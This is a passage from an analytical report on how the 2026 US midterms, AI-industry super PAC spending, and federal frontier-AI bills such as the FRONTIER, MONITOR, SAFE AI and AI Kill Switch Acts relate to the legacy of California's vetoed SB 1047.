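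A campaign like this can also warn other politicians. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the industry groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A state legislator who watched the race might reasonably decide that writing an AI bill wasn't worth $8 million of hostile advertising. But that legislator would also have seen Public First spend $15 million in support, and Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

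The choice of Bores is consistent with investors continuing the fight they had started in California, but it doesn't prove that they were. The RAISE Act was an obvious target for anyone who opposed state regulation of frontier models, including donors who had never read SB 1047.

### Wiener goes to Congress

Wiener did better, winning Pelosi's House seat in November 2026 over Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

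The result shows that writing SB 1047 did not end Wiener's career, even in the city where many of the bill's opponents worked. It is much weaker evidence that voters approved of the bill. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost a decade and was at least as well known for his laws on housing and on gay and transgender rights. Pelosi could also have preferred Chan for many reasons unrelated to AI.

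The election of Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, could still affect policy. The bill's opponents had told California to leave frontier safety to Congress, where he will be able to write bills from January 2027.

### Did the money work in November?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of this went to the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by 26 October.

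The results in four of those races show that the two networks' records had little to do with their views on regulation. Sataua gives the sums and votes.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centres | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Republican Aaron Flint, from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
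| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Democrat Jared Moskowitz, from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Republican Scott Singer, from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts, from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its candidate in Florida lost to one whom Leading the Future supported. Most Republicans backed by either network lost their close races. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost whatever the AI groups did.

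White's totals also require careful interpretation. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the day after the vote that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. But about two-thirds of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), adds that cryptocurrency groups raise their win rates by spending small sums on races their candidates were always going to win, so a high win rate wouldn't show much either.

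Voters did turn against one part of the AI industry, data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline", and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in TIME, reported that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. The dispute was about electricity, land and noise, which SB 1047 did not address. Leading the Future's spending may even have hurt Graham by tying her to an unpopular industry, though a single race can't establish that.

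Leading the Future and its donors wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but despite their spending, Congress had not done so by December 2026. The network ended the elections with just over $20 million left, so it could try again.

### Where the coalition came apart

By then some of the bill's 2024 opponents no longer agreed about state regulation. OpenAI had supported frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois, while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a network that wanted to override such laws. His donation shows that OpenAI could support state laws while its leaders wanted something quite different from Congress. But he gave the money personally, so it doesn't show that the company's support was insincere.

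OpenAI's leaders also lost enthusiasm for the super PAC. Brockman told staff he did not plan to make a second $25 million donation and called the subject "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). In October Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two months later he and Brockman publicly called for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI.

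OpenAI's position changed less than it appears. Its call for national standards was consistent with what it had told Wiener in 2024, but its support for state laws was new.

CalChamber had softened its position by 2025, and Fei-Fei Li had co-led the report behind SB 53. Andreessen and Horowitz changed their position much less. Their opposition outlasted the provisions they had complained about, as they were still paying for a campaign against state laws that contained no shutdown duty and no new liability for harm.

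The members of the 2024 coalition had no common organisation. They wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047 for reasons that ranged from open-source licences to foreign policy, and the veto achieved their only shared goal. This is probably why the best-financed members continued as a national campaign while most of the rest went back to their own concerns.

### From overriding state laws to leaving them alone

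Congress's proposals changed considerably during 2026. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*) that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have been audited twice a year. Labour unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

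In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

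Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte did not formally join her. Two stronger proposals followed. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and then a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three proposals in early December, when none had become law.

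| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
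| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system | Developer liability for models' unintended actions against others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. They go further in important respects than SB 1047, which let developers judge their own models and required no approval before release. Wiener had explicitly ruled out a licensing system like Schiff's, and the SAFE draft includes a form of the liability that Midha thought developers should never face. However, most of the SAFE draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

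Even the shutdown requirement returned in July, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Opponents of SB 1047 had used the phrase "kill switch" to frighten founders and researchers, but Lieu and Moran used it in the name of their bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and in the headline of the press release (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

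These bills show that other California Democrats were willing to lead on the issue, but they are little evidence of whether those who had opposed SB 1047 reconsidered. Schiff, Jacobs and Lieu were all in the House in August 2024, and none of them signed the letter asking Newsom for a veto. The eight who did sign, including Lofgren and Khanna, were a minority of the state's House Democrats.

A White House task force also acted, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. SB 1047 would have required such audits, but SB 53 does not. The Trump administration was therefore asking companies for more outside checking than California did, a year after it ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

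### Did the veto mobilize the bill's supporters?

Supporters of SB 1047 had as much reason as its opponents to learn from 2024, and several stayed active in AI policy. Wiener wrote SB 53. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, campaigned against the federal moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation had responded to the veto by asking Pelosi and her colleagues to lead on national policy. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, later founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

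Carson is the clearest personal link between the veto and the pro-regulation super PACs, but he and Stewart were responding to a more recent event, the investors' launch of Leading the Future. Sledge reports that Public First launched months later to counter that group's influence. If SB 1047 contributed to Leading the Future, it also contributed indirectly to Public First, but its share of the credit shrinks with each step.

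Anthropic's role changed more than anyone's. In 2024 it stopped short of asking Newsom to sign the bill, but by 2026 it was funding a network that campaigned for regulation. The veto may have convinced the company that good arguments were not enough in Sacramento, but its far greater wealth and a new, well-financed opponent could also explain the change.

Public opinion is an even less certain case. Large majorities of Californians already supported SB 1047 when pollsters described it to them, so the veto wasn't needed to convince people that AI required rules. In 2024, politicians lacked evidence that voters cared enough to act on that view. By 2026, concern about data centres and job losses had provided much of that evidence. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress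 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff gave a different reason for acting. He cited warnings from experts and executives that the technology was advancing faster than they had expected, and wrote that the biggest AI companies were now "clamoring for regulation".
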